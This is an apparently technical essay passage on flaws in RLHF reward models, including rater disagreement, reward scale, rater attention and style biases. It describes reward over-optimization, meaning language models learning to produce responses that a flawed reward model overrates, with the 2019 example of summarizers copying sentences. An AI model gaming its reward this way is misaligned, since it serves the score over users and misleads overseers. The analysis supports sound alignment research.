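In the last row, the reward model estimates a spread of scores for each response and uses a value near the bottom of the spread. A response that some raters would score high and others low then loses to one that all raters find acceptable. The failure rate fell by almost half, while accuracy dropped by two points. Using the low value was necessary, because the same model failed more often than the ordinary one (32.1% of the time) when it used the average of the spread. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

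Single comparisons aren't enough to separate the groups. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, exactly as if nobody could tell the responses apart. A full ranking from each rater would show the difference, since no one puts B first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that pairwise preferences can't identify the types of rater and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

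### The free constant and the scale

Burges and colleagues trained on score differences, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. The same is true of a reward model, where the constant can vary from prompt to prompt without changing the best policy, meaning the language model that training would ideally produce.

The constant does matter when comparing rewards between prompts. A response with a reward of 3 to one prompt may be worse than a response with a reward of 1 to another, so a developer can't use a fixed cutoff to discard poor responses. A reward also doesn't show whether a response is good enough. In the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzes, 17.0% were for "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. A choice between two responses can't record either verdict, and a reward model trained on such choices will give one of two bad responses the higher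 score. Part of the rise in "both are bad" votes remained after adjusting for changes in the prompts, the models and the website, which the study attributes to voters' rising standards. Bradley–Terry scores stay the same if standards rise equally for all models.

The scale of the scores affects the trained model, so it matters how consistent the raters were. Suppose careful raters prefer one response to another 88% of the time, and hurried raters prefer it only 73% of the time. The fitted reward differences are about 2 and 1. A search engine would put the preferred item first in both cases. If both responses were equally probable before training and the penalty constant β is 1, the ideal trained model makes the preferred response about 7.4 times as probable as the other using the careful raters' scores, but only 2.7 times using the hurried raters' scores. Rescaling the whole reward model,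 as Ziegler and colleagues did, doesn't correct for raters who are more consistent on some prompts than on others.

Scale also determines how often a model gives the response that a minority prefers. In the example of the 60% and the 40%, the reward difference was 0.29. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal model gives response A 57% of the time, the same as its share of the votes. With β = 0.1, it gives A 95% of the time. Liu, Long and their coauthors studied the limit in which β goes to zero, where a fully trained model is prone to collapse to a single response.

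One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the language model to write responses that beat a rival model's, using predicted win probabilities instead of scores. In the same limit, the model keeps producing several different responses unless a majority prefers one response to each of the others.

### Responses that nobody compared

A search engine's ranking function sorts a fixed set of pages that another program has found, so a weakness in the function shows only if an affected page is in that set. Rendle described how recommendation models trained on displayed items tend to do poorly when they have to search the whole catalog. Reinforcement learning exposes a reward model's weaknesses even more, because the language model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

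Suppose the original language model writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts. People would dislike it, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 5, while all ordinary responses get 0. A training set of 5,000 pairs would contain about one such response, too few to correct the mistake. The table shows how often the ideal trained model would write it.

| Penalty constant β | Share of responses with the mistake |
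|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.25 | more than 99.9% |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling all the rewards. In over-optimization, the average reward keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving, so the score that training maximizes doesn't reveal the problem. Xing cites work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton on scaling laws for over-optimization as the source for the finding that reward models degrade under optimization pressure. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen language models exploit a weakness in the labels in 2019, when their summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the article.

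A benchmark on which a reward model chooses among four given responses tests the task a search engine performs. It gives little information about which responses a language model will produce when it is trained to get high scores. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained language models on their preference models, in three rounds. When the preference model was based on Gemma-2B, the final language model won 46.8% of its comparisons on the benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% after standard training on Bradley–Terry scores. That gap is wider than the gaps on RewardBench 2, but the two runs also used different training algorithms, and GPT-4-Turbo, rather than people, judged the responses.

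Two results from these experiments illustrate how optimization can expose problems that ranking a fixed set of candidates doesn't. Training on the general preference model tended to produce longer responses, so Huang and colleagues included a benchmark that adjusts win rates for length. With the larger Llama as the preference model, the win rate peaked at 45.5% after the second round and then declined. The decline may be mild over-optimization, but noise in the judgments could also explain it.

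### Whether a choice reveals quality

Learning from clicks works only if people click on a result because it is good. The best-known violation is position bias, the tendency to click on results because they are ranked near the top. Training a reward model on comparisons similarly relies on people preferring a response because it is better. In principle, a person comparing two responses has looked at both, but reading closely takes effort, and length or confident wording is easier to notice than an error several paragraphs in.

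Xing models this with an attention factor. The log odds that a rater prefers one response to another are

η + β_z · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful rater would find, β_z is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is a preference that has nothing to do with quality, such as a liking for a familiar format. (The factor β_z is unrelated to the penalty constant β.) If Δ is 4 and the attention is 0.1, the log odds are 0.4 and the better response wins 60% of the time. If Δ is only 0.4 and the rater gives it full attention, the result is the same. A reward model treats both as a small difference in quality. In the first case, however, one response may be much worse in a way that is hard to see, and safety problems are often of that kind.

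Clicks similarly depend on both whether a user looked at a result and whether it was relevant, but a search engine can separate the two by swapping results. Showing the same pair of responses to more raters doesn't help as much, because each of them may miss the same flaw. It is also expensive, because the number of labels needed to identify the better response grows with the inverse square of the attention, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels.

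Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three responses, but its advantages are subtle. Raters prefer it to B 52% of the time and to C 55% of the time. B's advantage over C is obvious, and raters prefer B 90% of the time. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first for the same reason as in the Borda example, although here the raters all agree about what is good.

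Response times may help to distinguish a close comparison from a difficult one. Xing analyzed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The choices showed which bar was closer but carried almost no information about how much closer (0.0001 bits per choice). Response times carried 0.035 bits, and the average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Participants also differed sixfold in how strongly the same difference affected their choices. The task was perceptual and had a correct answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Companies that collect such comparisons could easily record response times, though.

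A steady bias toward some style is harder to detect than uneven attention. If raters add the same bonus to every flattering or neatly formatted response, the bonus becomes part of the score and preferences stay transitive, so a test for cycles does not detect it. Training then rewards the style as if it were quality. Xing makes this point about formats and concise answers, and cites work on reward models whose scores partly reflect response length.

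Chatbot rankings correct for such biases much as search engines correct for position. Arena's style control adds measurements of presentation to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log odds of a win are

s_A − s_B + γ · (f_A − f_B),

where f measures a feature such as the length of the response or its number of headings, and γ is the fitted effect of that feature. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a log odds of 0.41, and the fitted effect of A's extra headings accounts for 0.25. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies this method to Compar:IA, a French chatbot arena. Because each model keeps its own coefficient, the estimated effect of a feature comes from differences that remain after allowing for how good the models are in general.

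Style control can remove some real quality from the comparison, a problem position correction doesn't have because a result's rank is not part of its quality. Headings can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be longer because it is more complete, so raters may have good reasons to reward both. Style control therefore estimates how people would vote if the two responses looked alike, which is different from how good the responses are. Search engines can check their position correction by swapping results at random. The corresponding test for style would be to show raters the same content in two formats, and a regression on existing votes can't replace it.
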